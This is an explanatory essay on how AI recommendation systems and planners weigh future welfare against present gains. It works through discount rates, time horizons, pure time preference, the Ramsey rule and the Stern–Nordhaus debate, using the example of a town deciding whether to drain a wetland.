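# How AI Recommendations Should Weigh Long-Term Welfare Against Present Gains

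## Where time enters a recommendation

Many recommendations trade something now against something later. A doctor might recommend a diet that takes effort this month but improves health in old age. An engineer might propose a dam that would supply power within ten years but might leave the river without fish in fifty. Economists call such decisions intertemporal choices and usually analyze them by discounting, which gives an effect less weight the later it arrives. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, date the subject to 1834, when the Scottish economist John Rae asked why some nations save more than others. Economists and philosophers still disagree about whether later effects should count for less and, if so, by how much.

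AI systems now make many recommendations of this sort, and each recommendation gives later effects some weight, even if nobody chose that weight. The systems come in three broad kinds. A feed ranks items such as videos, posts or products and shows a user the top of the ranking. A chat assistant responds when someone asks for advice. A planner compares whole sequences of actions, such as those for running a reservoir or a delivery fleet, then chooses one and recommends its first step.

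### A town and its wetland

Suppose a town asks an AI system whether to drain a wetland. Draining it yields 5 million a year for 20 years and nothing afterwards. Keeping it provides flood protection and fish worth 2 million a year forever. The benefits arrive at the end of each year, and the figures are adjusted for inflation.

Keeping the wetland brings in more money in total than draining it. Draining brings in 100 million, while keeping it brings in that much by year 50 and continues to bring in money afterwards. But this comparison counts a payment in year 300 the same as one next December, which most official appraisals don't do.

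The discount rate determines how much less an effect counts for each year of delay. By convention, a rate of 3.5% means dividing the effect's weight by 1.035 for each year. The discount factor is the resulting weight, which is 1/(1 + r)^t for an effect t years away at a rate r. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), the British finance ministry's rules for comparing public projects, uses 3.5% for the first 30 years, which gives a factor of 0.966 after one year, 0.503 after twenty and 0.356 after thirty. Present value is the sum of all effects, each multiplied by its discount factor.

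At a discount rate of r, draining the wetland is worth 5 × (1 − (1 + r)^−20)/r million, and keeping it is worth 2/r million.

| Discount rate | Draining (millions) | Keeping (millions) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.2 | 200 | keep |
| 2% | 81.8 | 100 | keep |
| about 2.6% | 77.3 | 77.3 | neither |
| 3% | 74.4 | 66.7 | drain |
| 3.5% | 71.1 | 57.1 | drain |

The break-even rate is the discount rate at which the two options tie. Setting the formulas equal gives (1 + r)^20 = 5/3, so r is about 2.6%. Every row of the table assumes the same wetland, crops and fish, so the results differ only because the discount rate does. A consultant who reported only "draining is worth 14 million more" would omit that this figure depends as much on the discount rate as on the land.

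Real disputes about the rate are about this large. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report commissioned by HM Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend 3% instead of 3.5%. The town would still drain at 3%, but not at 2.5%.

### Four places to set the weight

A system's builders set the weight of later effects through the discount factor, which gets most of the attention, and also through their choices of which outcomes to measure, how far ahead to count them and whose gains and losses to include.

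Choosing which outcomes to count comes before choosing a discount rate. If the town's system has figures for crop sales but none for floods or fish, keeping the wetland scores zero whether the rate is 1% or 10%. Feeds have a similar problem. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, estimates how much recommendations increase viewing. It makes no precise claim about whether viewers end up better off, because the reasons people watch more can have different implications for their welfare. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest added rewards for later outcomes, which its feed balances against immediate engagement. The rewards cover deeper engagement within a session, patterns of negative engagement, and whether users take up uses beyond their established interests. They improved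 measures of engagement and retention in live experiments, but users who keep coming back aren't necessarily glad they do.

The measured outcome is harder to identify for a chat assistant. If its developers train it on ratings people give right after reading an answer, the training includes nothing about what happens to those people a year later.

The time horizon is the date after which a system no longer counts effects. A short horizon can favor present gains even when the discount rate is low. With a 20-year horizon, the town should drain the wetland at any rate, because draining yields 5 million rather than 2 million in each year that counts. Even with a 50-year horizon and a 1% rate, draining is worth 90.2 million and keeping the wetland 78.4 million. Keeping it is worth more only once the horizon reaches 61 years. Since 2018, HM Treasury has limited its calculations to 125 years. At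 a flat 3.5%, that limit removes less than 1 million from the value of the wetland, but at 1% it would remove about 58 million. Because the same horizon can have a small effect at one rate and a large effect at another, a system's documentation would have to state both before anyone could judge either.

A planner often has a discount factor in its code, written γ (gamma), which applies at each step of the plan. A feed may instead have separate weights for immediate and later rewards, which have a similar effect but aren't tied to a number of years. A chat assistant may have no explicit number, in which case its weighting appears only in its advice. A declared rate can also vary by type of effect. HM Treasury discounts effects on health and life at 1.5% a year, compared with its standard rate of 3.5%, so an effect twenty years away keeps 74% of its weight if it is a life saved and 50% if it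 is property saved. A wetland that protects a town from floods saves both, so its present value depends on how much of the benefit the analyst classifies as health.

The last setting is whose welfare counts. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the main handbook behind the discounting guidance, defines social value as a proposal's value to residents of the United Kingdom. Under that definition, a downstream fishery in another country adds nothing to the wetland's 2 million. In a feed, the user's welfare competes with the company's. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes this contrast in terms of regret: researchers typically study what the platform lost through a poor recommendation, and only a few have studied what the user lost by following it.

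### Why a constant rate keeps a plan stable

The wetland table uses exponential discounting, in which the weight falls by a constant percentage: the step from year 1 to year 2 costs an effect the same share of its weight as the step from year 40 to year 41. Under hyperbolic discounting the fall is steep at first and then flattens. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* gives the common formula, which it credits to James Mazur:

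V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, k is a constant that sets how quickly value declines, and V is the reward's value at the moment of choice.

Frederick and colleagues describe the pattern that makes this formula attractive to psychologists. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. If k is 0.2 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/1.2, or about $91.70, today, so the person takes the $100 now. For the later pair, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/7, or about $14.30, today, and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/7.2, or about $15.30, so the person plans to wait for the $110. On day 30, the choice is again between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and the person takes the $100 despite having learned nothing new.

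An exponential discounter never reverses its preference between two payments when both are delayed by the same amount. If the weight on a payment falls by 10% for each day of delay, $100 today is worth $100 and $110 tomorrow is worth $99. When both payments are pushed back 30 days, they are worth $4.24 and $4.20. Both values have shrunk by the same proportion, so the discounter still prefers the $100.

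Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved the general result. A person in 1956 plans how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 according to the relative weight of those two years. When 1957 comes, the person keeps the plan if the relative weight is unchanged and revises the plan if it has changed. If a year's weight depends only on its distance from the present, the relative weight of two neighbouring years stays the same only if every year of delay reduces value by the same percentage. In the hyperbolic example, one day's delay reduces a reward's value by 17% when the reward is immediate and by under 3% when it is a month away, so the relative weight changes as the date approaches.

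That result has two conditions that are easy to overlook. First, the weight has to depend on distance from now. In Strotz's example, a person who values champagne more on a particular date because it is a birthday can keep to a plan without a constant rate. Second, the rate has to stay the same from one decision to the next. Frederick and colleagues point out that someone who applies one constant rate this year and a different constant rate next year will also abandon plans. Official appraisals can also be inconsistent over time. HM Treasury lowers its rate from 3.5% to 3% after year 30, counting from the date of the appraisal, so this year's appraisal divides by 1.03 for the step between years 30 and 31, while an appraisal twelve months later divides by 1.035 for the same two calendar years.

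This matters in practice for software that replans at every step. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that some common discount functions make an artificial agent change its plan over time, sometimes with very poor results. The agent's planning horizon can also cause this. According to *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), an agent with a fixed final date is consistent, but one whose fixed-length window slides forward is not. For example, a forestry planner that does not discount might look ten years ahead while managing a stand of timber that gains value every year. It plans to fell the stand in year ten. A year later the window has moved, so it plans to fell in year eleven, and it keeps postponing this way every year without ever felling the timber.

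A constant discount rate guarantees that the town will stick to its decision about the wetland, however, but gives no reason to think the decision was good. Callender (2021), in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, describes someone who discounts at a constant 50% a week and so always turns down $110 in favour of $100 a week earlier, however far off both payments are. Callender also argues that non-exponential discounting is often rational, which would make the usual effort to correct it a mistake. Even if Callender is right, a system's builder should know whether its advice will reverse merely because time has passed, since the town cannot refill a drained wetland each time the ranking changes.

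The hyperbola also probably doesn't describe how people discount on the wetland's timescale. In the studies that Frederick and colleagues reviewed, people's implied discount rates fell as the delay grew, but the decline disappeared when the reviewers excluded studies with horizons of a year or less. Taken literally, the formula also gives a perpetual benefit infinite value, because the sum of 2/(1 + kD) over all future years grows without limit for any k. Keeping the wetland would therefore win automatically unless someone imposed a horizon. Hyperbolic discounting is more relevant to short-term choices, such as whether to open an app tonight, than to land use over a century.

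### What "long-term welfare" runs together

Suppose a resident of the town is thirty and will live to eighty, and everyone shares the yearly proceeds equally. Without discounting, she receives the same total from draining as from keeping, because 20 payments of 5 million equal 50 payments of 2 million. Her choice is whether to have more money until she is fifty and none after, or a smaller amount until she is eighty. Since she lives with the consequences either way, there is a case for asking her which she prefers.

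Nobody can consult the people who will live in the town after she dies. Keeping the wetland gives them 2 million a year and draining it gives them nothing, so the dispute between her and them is about distribution. The discount rate largely determines how much weight they get. At 1%, payments after year 50 make up 61% of the present value of keeping the wetland; at 3.5%, they make up 18%.

Economists have used the same mathematics for trade-offs between generations and trade-offs within one person's life. In *Intertemporal Choice*, Ericson and Laibson (2018) recount how Phelps and Pollak devised a discounting formula in 1968 in which each period stood for a generation, and how behavioural economists later adopted it, using each period to represent part of one person's life. But an argument that a person is entitled to neglect her own old age does not so easily justify neglecting somebody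 else's.

HM Treasury partly accounts for the difference by requiring analysts to repeat the calculation without pure time preference when a project runs beyond 50 years. Pure time preference is the part of the rate that counts welfare for less only because it comes later. For the wetland, the standard schedule, with its falling rates and 125-year limit, favours draining by 71.1 million to 59.6 million. The reduced schedule, which starts at 3%, falls to 0.86% after year 300 and has no cut-off, favours keeping the wetland by about 75.2 million to 74.4 million. Roughly 6 million of that 75.2 million arrives after year 125, so benefits to people who will live in the town more than a century from now decide the result. Freeman and Groom would drop this second calculation and use a single rate. For projects that span generations, they would add a table of undiscounted benefits year by year, so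 that officials can discuss fairness separately.

The 2 million a year covers only flood protection and fish, which are services to people. It leaves out the wetland's herons unless somebody puts a value on them. The figure also stays at 2 million forever, though the wetland would be worth more in a century if most others had gone. Freeman and Groom hold that this growing scarcity belongs in the yearly value of the benefit, not in a special discount rate for nature. A system can therefore use a very low discount rate, which gives later generations a lot of weight, and still recommend draining the wetland because it sets the yearly value too low.

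## Does welfare count for less because it comes later?

HM Treasury's standard calculation favours draining the wetland, but its second calculation, which leaves out pure time preference, favours keeping it. So it matters whether pure time preference belongs in the calculation.

Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, sets out the formula that most economists start from. In yearly steps, the value of a whole future is

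V = Σ Δ(t) × N(t) × u(t)

Here N(t) is the number of people alive in year t, u(t) is the welfare of each of them, and Δ(t) is the weight on that year. If Δ(t) = 1/(1 + δ)^t, then δ is the rate of pure time preference. Greaves points out that including Δ(t) doesn't commit anyone to discounting, because Δ(t) could equal 1 in every year.

The formula adds up welfare, not money. An extra pound may do less good in a century because people will be richer by then, but Cowen (2007) notes in *Caring about the Distant Future* that an analyst can allow for this without a separate discount rate for time. The dispute about δ is about any discount that remains after such allowances.

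To isolate the effect of δ, suppose the townspeople never get richer, so that a million buys the same welfare in any year. In *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*, Mogensen (2019) contrasts two economists of climate change: William Nordhaus, who sets δ at 1.5% a year, and Nicholas Stern, who sets it at 0.1%, solely to account for the risk of human extinction. At 1.5%, keeping the wetland is worth 133 million and draining it 86 million. At 0.1%, the figures are 2,000 million and 99 million. The town keeps the wetland at both rates, but the extra money needed to persuade it to drain rises from 48 million at Nordhaus's rate to 1,900 million at Stern's.

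### The argument from impartiality

The case for setting δ at zero is short:

1. A person's welfare counts equally, whoever the person is.
2. The date at which someone lives is not a morally relevant difference between people.
3. So equal amounts of welfare count equally, whatever their dates, and δ should be zero.

Henry Sidgwick held that, from a universal point of view, the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper on saving shaped the modern economics of discounting, called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination. He may have been less sure than this sounds. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, quote another passage in which Ramsey says he sees the world in perspective, in time as well as in space, and that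 the eventual death of everything has a present value of almost nothing.

Nordhaus has attributed Stern's position to British utilitarianism, but Mogensen points out that John Rawls, utilitarianism's best-known critic, also rejected pure time preference. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) reports that most philosophers argue against discounting welfare merely because it is in the future, and cites John Broome and an essay by Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit.

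A traditional test applies the discount rate to the past. Cleopatra died about 2,055 years ago. At 1% a year, her life would count for 1.01^2055 times as much as a life today, or as much as about 760 million people now alive. *In Defence of Temporal Discounting in Longtermist Ethics*, a forum post, recounts a stronger version in which she outweighs everyone now alive. At 1%, that is false of Cleopatra but would be true of an Egyptian who lived about 240 years before her.

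This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks earlier welfare is simply worth more. It is less of a problem for someone who thinks each generation may favour the people near it, since that view implies only that Cleopatra was entitled to put one contemporary ahead of 760 million of us. The forum post's author agrees that she should have left us out of her decisions, but on the grounds that she could not predict how they would affect us.

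Parfit's *The Further Future* separates this point about prediction from discounting for time. An analyst can give predictions about distant centuries less weight because they are often less likely to be right. It doesn't follow that a correct prediction deserves less weight because the event is far away. If radioactive waste escapes in 400 years, people may have a remedy by then, which lowers the expected number of deaths. A 5% discount rate instead gives less weight to the deaths that still happen. Parfit wrote that at this rate one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. The rate is hardly easier to defend with the correct figure, which is about 285 million. Compounding doesn't bring it to a billion until about year 426.

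### Following the rate people reveal

Some economists reply that analysts should not set δ by moral argument. People pay interest to have things sooner and demand interest for waiting, and on this descriptive view a policy meant to serve them should use the rate their behaviour reveals. The opposing, prescriptive view is that the rate needs an ethical justification. Beard and Kaczmarek report that Ramsey kept δ in his equations partly for descriptive purposes, because a society's long-run interest rate depends on the time preference of whoever is indifferent between saving and borrowing, whether or not anyone can defend that preference.

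The descriptive view only partly achieves its appealing aim of keeping the analyst's own morals out of the calculation. As *Description, prescription and the choice of discount rates* explains, somebody still has to decide whose preferences count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and observation alone can't settle any of these questions. Measuring preferences by market behaviour leaves out people not yet born, because they can't lend or borrow. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, add that most financial markets have serious failures, so their interest rates don't clearly reflect even the preferences of the living.

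A person's impatience about her own life is also weak evidence of what she owes to others. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) grants that impatience may be irrational, but argues that caring about a basketball team may be too, and that a theory that values satisfied preferences has to count both. If the costs of her impatience fall on someone else, satisfying her preference doesn't make up for them.

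The descriptive and prescriptive camps may be closer than they sound. Kelleher, in *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, distinguishes five approaches to the social discount rate, criticises two and argues that the other three are partly compatible. Market returns, for instance, show what else the town could do with its money, which matters to a prescriptive analyst too. But a feed that learns only from clicks is an extreme case of the descriptive view, since it treats whatever impatience its users show as the right amount.

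### Owing more to people near us

Mogensen defends a different reason for a positive δ, which Kenneth Arrow and several other economists had raised before him. He argues that people may favour their children, favour their grandchildren somewhat less, and so on down the family tree, and that a positive δ can roughly represent this decline. Philosophers call reasons like these agent-relative, because they depend on who is acting. The philosopher Simon Caney argues that a person's place in time should not affect their moral status. Mogensen replies that people can care more about someone without ranking anyone's status lower. He cares more about his wife than about strangers, for example, but doesn't think everyone else should care more about her.

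Parfit raised two objections to using kinship to justify an ordinary discount rate. First, he held that special relationships make no difference when the effect is a grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, since most people think it worse to steer a runaway trolley into one's own child than into a stranger. Second, Parfit pointed out that kinship adds to the concern we owe everyone, so a descendant should never count for less than a stranger does now, which rules out a constant rate. Only someone who would put one living relative ahead of 1,710 living strangers could accept discounting at 1.5% for 500 years, and Mogensen considers that excessive clan loyalty. At that rate, a person who puts one relative ahead of ten strangers would have to stop discounting after about 155 years.

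A discount rate that falls over time makes plans unstable, as the previous section showed. Mogensen accepts this because successive generations are different people with different loyalties, and he sees no reason they should agree on a plan. That is a fair answer for a society, but a planning system that recalculates every year would still reverse its advice.

Kinship also gives no reason to favour present strangers over future ones. A resident of a rich country may be equally unrelated to the poor of another country today and to the poor of that country in 2126, so kinship gives her no reason to prefer helping the first group. Mogensen avoids this difficulty by asking what everyone now alive should do together. The next generation are the children of that whole group, and later generations are more distant relatives, so humanity acting jointly might have reason to discount later welfare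 even if no individual could apply the same rate to everyone. This may work for a climate treaty, but it is less useful to the town council, which acts for a few thousand people and whose decisions affect strangers downstream.

Beard and Kaczmarek offer another argument, from the fact that causes run only forwards in time. Imagine miners trapped in two shafts, A and B, with a tunnel that lets people pass only from A to B. Miners in A can get help only from others in A, while miners in B can get it from either shaft. If every rescuer cared equally about everyone, the miners in B would receive more care in total, so those in A should favour their own. Similarly, people alive now can get help only from each other, while later people can get it both from people alive now and from each other. But this assumes that later people can provide the help in question. Nobody in 2126 can prevent the town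 from draining its wetland in 2026, so here only the present generation can help, and the argument seems to favour giving later people more weight.

### Asking too much of the present

If later years count fully and continue forever, almost any sacrifice now appears worthwhile for a permanent gain. Giving up 1 million for a return of 1,000 a year breaks even after a thousand years, and the net gain then grows without limit. Arrow, who credited the point to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, concluded that a zero discount rate would require the present generation to save an unacceptable amount.

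How much saving a low discount rate on future welfare (δ) implies also depends on other assumptions. In a simple growth model where capital always earns a return of r, the best share of income to save is (r − δ)/(ηr), where η measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If r is 4% and η is 1, so that doubling someone's income halves the value of another pound to them, Stern's δ of 0.1% implies saving 97.5% of income. Almost everyone would reject that. But raising δ to 1.5% only lowers the share to 62.5%, while keeping δ at 0.1% and raising η to 2 lowers it to 49%. So if 97.5% seems absurd, that is at least as much a reason to doubt the value of η, or the model's assumption that investment never becomes less productive, as it is to doubt the low δ.

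The objection may also concern duty more than value. Greaves distinguishes which outcome is better from what someone must do about it. Many philosophers think people may give some priority to themselves and their families even when a stranger would gain more. If so, the right response to excessive demands is a limit on how much any generation has to give up. A discount rate is a poor substitute for that limit because it also reduces the weight given to harm that the present generation does to later ones. A town that drains its wetland, for example, is using up something its successors would otherwise have had, not refusing to make a heroic sacrifice for them.

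### People who may never exist

Humanity might die out before the later benefits arrive. Discounting for this risk is compatible with impartiality, because it doesn't make anyone's welfare less important if they do live. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, set δ at 0.1% a year, solely to account for the risk of extinction. This weights each year's welfare by the probability that humanity survives until then, which is 90% after a century, 61% after 500 years and 37% after a thousand.

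Even 0.1% is not an obviously small risk. Beard and Kaczmarek cite a calculation that, at this level, people would be more likely to die in a human extinction than in a car crash. They also stress that δ should include only background risk, such as an asteroid strike, and not risk from the decision itself. A project that raised the yearly risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.2% would cut humanity's expected future from about 1,000 years to about 500. An analyst who discounted the outcomes both with and without the project at 0.2% would miss its main drawback.

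Parfit preferred to leave extinction out of δ and count it among the expected consequences of each option. Beard and Kaczmarek regard this as mostly a dispute about terms, since the two methods can give the same result. For software, though, keeping extinction risk separate from δ is more practical, because someone can update the risk estimate without reopening the ethical question.

Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern work out when extinction discounting gives a consistent ranking that also treats people equally. They start from an old test of fairness, in which the person choosing a policy has an equal chance of turning out to be anyone affected by it, so each of n people gets a probability of 1/n. Equal chances are impossible with infinitely many people, because any positive probability repeated forever adds up to more than 1. They instead treat people equally on the condition that they come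 to exist, which makes each person's weight proportional to the chance that their generation will exist. Chichilnisky and colleagues show that maximising expected total welfare is then coherent if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and everyone's welfare lies between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum.

The assumption about numbers can be wrong. With a stable population and a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, the expected total is about a thousand years' worth of births. If the population grew by 0.5% a year forever, the expected size of each generation would keep rising despite the risk, and the total would be infinite. The total would also be infinite if humanity had a real chance of becoming permanently safe. Schmidt and Barrett discuss the controversial hypothesis that extinction risk is high for the next century or so and very low afterwards. If the risk were 0.1%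 a year for a century and then fell to zero, every later generation would have a weight of about 90%.

### An endless future

Without discounting, a wetland that yields 2 million a year forever and one that yields 1 million a year forever both have infinite value, so comparing their totals can't show that the first is better. An analyst can rank these two by comparing them year by year, but no such method satisfies every condition that economists would like to impose.

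In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond proved that no complete and consistent ranking of endless sequences of welfare, with one number for each generation, can meet three conditions that look mild. First, a sequence should rank higher if one generation gains and none loses. Second, the ranking should treat generations equally, so that swapping the welfare of two of them doesn't change a sequence's rank. Third, the ranking should be continuous, meaning that tiny changes in welfare don't cause jumps in it.

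A simpler argument shows where the conflict comes from, although it uses a stronger form of continuity than the theorem needs. Suppose only the first generation has any welfare, one unit of it. Equal treatment implies that moving the unit to generation 2, or to generation 2 million, makes no difference. As the unit moves later, the sequence matches a future with no welfare for more and more generations. Under this form of continuity, the future with no welfare must then rank equally with the others. One unit of welfare is therefore worth the same as none, which contradicts the condition that a gain to one generation is an improvement. A good objection to this argument is that its form of continuity already assumes that welfare counts for almost nothing if it comes late enough. The objection doesn't apply to Diamond's theorem, which holds even when two sequences count as close only if every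 generation's welfare is close.

Arrow took results of this kind as a strong argument for discounting. Chichilnisky and colleagues disagree, since extinction discounting avoids the contradiction by ruling out futures with infinitely many expected people. Graciela Chichilnisky had earlier proposed another way out. She objected that under ordinary discounting, once one option is ahead, nothing that happens only to sufficiently distant generations can reverse the result. She called this a dictatorship of the present. A criterion that looked only at the distant future would be a dictatorship of the future. Her own criterion combines the two:

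V = (1 − ω) × (discounted sum of welfare) + ω × (the level at which welfare settles in the long run)

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, so neither the present nor the distant future can be ignored.

One drawback is that someone has to choose ω, because the theory doesn't supply a value. The criterion also doesn't treat generations equally, because anyone born in a particular year still counts only through the discounted sum. It can also fail to identify any best plan. Suppose a flood wall costs 60 million and then saves 1 million a year forever. At a 2% discount rate the savings are worth 50 million, so building it now loses 10 million in the discounted sum but raises the long-run level. Building it next year raises the long-run level by the same amount and slightly reduces the discounted loss. If ω is large enough, the criterion ranks building the wall above never building it, but it always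 ranks waiting another year higher still.

### When the horizon is finite

A planner that stops counting welfare at a fixed year never adds up an infinite sum, so its builders can't use divergence or Diamond's theorem to justify a positive δ. They can set δ to zero, or to an estimate of background extinction risk, and every total will still be finite.

But a cut-off gives no weight to anyone who lives after it. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and the population stays steady, 88% of humanity's expected future lies beyond HM Treasury's 125-year limit. A 20-year horizon therefore favours draining the wetland even when the planner weighs everyone's welfare equally within those 20 years.

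The builders can correct for this by assigning a value to what remains in the plan's last year. This preserves the purpose of Chichilnisky's long-run term without requiring an endless future. With δ at zero, draining the wetland yields 60 million more over the 20 years than keeping it. The town should therefore keep the wetland if handing it on intact is worth more than 60 million, which equals thirty years of the wetland's yield.

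## Discounting for growth and for uncertainty

The calculations with δ assumed that the townspeople never get richer. If they do, a million arriving in fifty years adds less welfare than a million today, so an analyst who cares equally about both generations, and therefore sets δ to zero, will still discount the money.

Suppose average income in the town grows by 2% a year and so doubles in 35 years. An extra 100 probably does more for someone living on 20,000 a year than for someone living on 40,000. If it does twice as much, then 100 paid to the residents of 35 years from now should count for as much as 50 paid today. Money paid to the later residents counts for less here only because they are richer. If they were poorer, it would count for more.

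### The Ramsey rule

In the saving model, η (eta) measured how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. One more pound adds welfare in proportion to c^−η, where c is the person's consumption, so doubling consumption halves that gain when η is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when η is 2.

Now let everyone consume c today and c(1 + g)^t in year t, where g is the yearly growth of consumption. A pound in year t adds welfare in proportion to (c(1 + g)^t)^−η, and pure time preference multiplies that by 1/(1 + δ)^t. Dividing by the value of a pound today, c^−η, gives the weight on money in year t:

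1/[(1 + δ)(1 + g)^η]^t

This is an ordinary discount factor, 1/(1 + r)^t, with 1 + r equal to (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η. For small percentages that is very nearly

r = δ + ηg

This is the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey. The discount rate on money, r, is the rate of pure time preference, δ, plus η times the growth rate, g. Economists call r the consumption discount rate to distinguish it from δ, which applies to welfare itself. The approximation is good enough for most purposes. With δ at 1.5%, η at 2 and g at 2%, the sum is 5.5% and the exact figure is 5.6%.

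For the wetland, η can matter more than δ. If δ is zero and g is 2%, the discount rate is simply 2% times η. With η at 1 the town should keep the wetland, and with η at 1.5, which gives a rate of 3%, it should drain it. The recommendation changes when η is about 1.3. So two planners who both count every generation equally can still disagree about the wetland, because they disagree about how much another pound is worth to a richer person. (Both planners hold the wetland's yearly value at 2 million.)

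This makes η an ethical number as well as a technical one. It also applies to comparisons between rich and poor people alive today, which gives analysts a way to check it. HM Treasury had used 1 for comparisons over time and 1.3 for comparisons between people alive at the same time. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both, which means a pound is worth about 2.4 times as much to someone with half the income. A planner who sets η at 2 to justify a high discount rate should also be willing to value a pound a hundred times as much when it goes to someone with a tenth of the income, which would support far more redistribution than most governments attempt.

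The Ramsey rule also explains why HM Treasury has discounted health at 1.5% and most other things at 3.5%. An extra year of life isn't obviously worth less to a richer person, so the health rate leaves out the growth term, ηg, which was 2%. Freeman and Groom would rather convert health into money, let its value grow by about 2% a year and then apply the standard rate. The present value is almost the same, and every department can use one rate.

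### When later people are poorer

If consumption falls, g is negative and the Ramsey rule lowers the discount rate, possibly below zero. With δ at 0.1%, η at 2 and consumption shrinking by 1% a year, the rate is −1.9%, and a loss of 1,000 in a hundred years counts for about 6,800 today. A high η, often a reason to do less for later generations, is a reason to do much more for them when consumption is falling.

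Future growth is uncertain, and a single forecast leaves out the bad outcomes. Suppose there is an even chance that the town's consumption will double or halve, and η is 1. A project that pays 100 only if consumption doubles is worth 25 in today's money, because there is a half chance of a payment that counts for 50. A project that pays 100 only if consumption halves has the same expected payment but is worth 100, because the payment would count for 200.

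Freeman and Groom use this reasoning twice. They take half a percentage point off the basic rate because deep recessions and other rare disasters make safe future benefits more valuable. They would also let a few projects, such as pandemic preparedness, use 1.5% instead of 3% because they bring benefits mainly when society is in serious trouble. At 1.5%, a benefit of 1,000 in thirty years is worth 640 today, compared with 412 at 3%.

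A wetland that stops a ruinous flood is somewhat similar, since it protects the town just when the town would otherwise be poorest. Freeman and Groom reserve the lower rate for severe risks to society as a whole, so the wetland wouldn't qualify. But a town council that expects a flood to wreck the local economy has the same reason to use a lower rate.

### Stern against Nordhaus

The best-known dispute about these numbers took place between 2006 and 2008, when the Stern Review called for large, immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions and Nordhaus argued for a slower start. The first two rows of this table give the usual summary of their assumptions. The other two rows swap their values of δ and change nothing else.

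| Assumptions | δ | η | g | r | Loss of 1,000 in 100 years, valued today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 249 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 5 |
| Stern with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 63 |
| Nordhaus with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | 18 |

Using a single rate for each man simplifies their work, since growth varied over time in both analyses and the Stern Review ran many possible growth paths. Still, the table shows how Stern could value the same damage a century away about fifty times as highly as Nordhaus. Stern's rate favours keeping the wetland, which is worth 143 million kept and 87 million drained, while Nordhaus's rate favours draining it, at 60 million drained and 36 million kept.

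δ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, and η and g account for the rest. The dispute is therefore only partly about whether future generations matter, though people often describe it that way. If Nordhaus had accepted Stern's δ and changed nothing else, he would have valued the loss at 18, still much closer to his own figure than to Stern's.

Nordhaus chose δ and η together so that his model would roughly match the returns people earn on investments. Lowering δ would therefore require raising η to keep that match, and the discount rate would hardly change. Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, traces the disagreement between Nordhaus and Stern to the reason for helping later people. The market-based approach associated with Nordhaus counts later people because people today care about them, whereas Stern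 counts them regardless of how much their ancestors care. Eden also shows that parental love gives no reason to change δ if population grows steadily and earlier parents' preferences count too, because it then raises every generation's weight equally.

Stern's choice of η is also open to challenge. In the simple growth model, his δ implies that people should save an implausibly high share of their income, and raising η from 1 to 2 roughly halves that share. The same change raises his discount rate from 1.4% to 2.7%, so the loss of 1,000 counts for 70 instead of 249. Raising η to avoid absurd amounts of saving therefore also means giving much less weight to climate damage, at least if people keep getting richer.

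### Why an uncertain rate falls over time

In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about the right discount rate is itself a reason to use lower rates for more distant years. Suppose the rate will be either 1% forever or 7% forever, with equal odds. Weitzman averaged the present values calculated at each rate, rather than averaging the rates to get 4%, because a rate is only a means of calculating what a future payment is worth.

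| Years until a payment of 1,000 | Value at 1% | Value at 7% | Average value | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 905 | 508 | 707 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 370 | 1 | 185 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 51 | almost 0 | 25 | 1.2% |

The effective rate is the constant rate that would give the average value. It falls because the 7% case soon contributes almost nothing to that average. By year 100, over 99% of the average comes from the 1% case. Discounting at 4% would have valued the payment at 20 instead of 185.

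In 2004, the French economist Christian Gollier made this look arbitrary by pointing out that an analyst could just as well ask what today's money will be worth in year 100. By then, £1 grows to £2.70 at 1% and to £868 at 7%, an average of about £435. Matching a payment of £1,000 in year 100 therefore takes £2.30 today, which implies an effective rate of 6.3%. With this method, the effective rate rises towards 7% as the horizon lengthens. The two methods use the same odds and look equally reasonable, but their results differ by a factor of eighty.

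Gollier and Weitzman's joint answer, published in 2010, is that the value of a pound depends on which rate turns out to be true, which both simple averages ignore. In the easiest case, η is 1 and people live off their investments and save the optimal amount. They consume the same amount today whatever the rate, but in year 100 they consume about 320 times as much if the rate is 7% as they do if it is 1%. An extra pound in that year is therefore worth about 320 times as much if the rate is 1%. Once Gollier's calculation includes that difference, the average growth of a pound drops from 435 to 5.4, and the 1,000 is worth 185 today, as in Weitzman's. Other values of η change the numbers, but the two methods still agree, and the rate still falls towards the lowest possible one.

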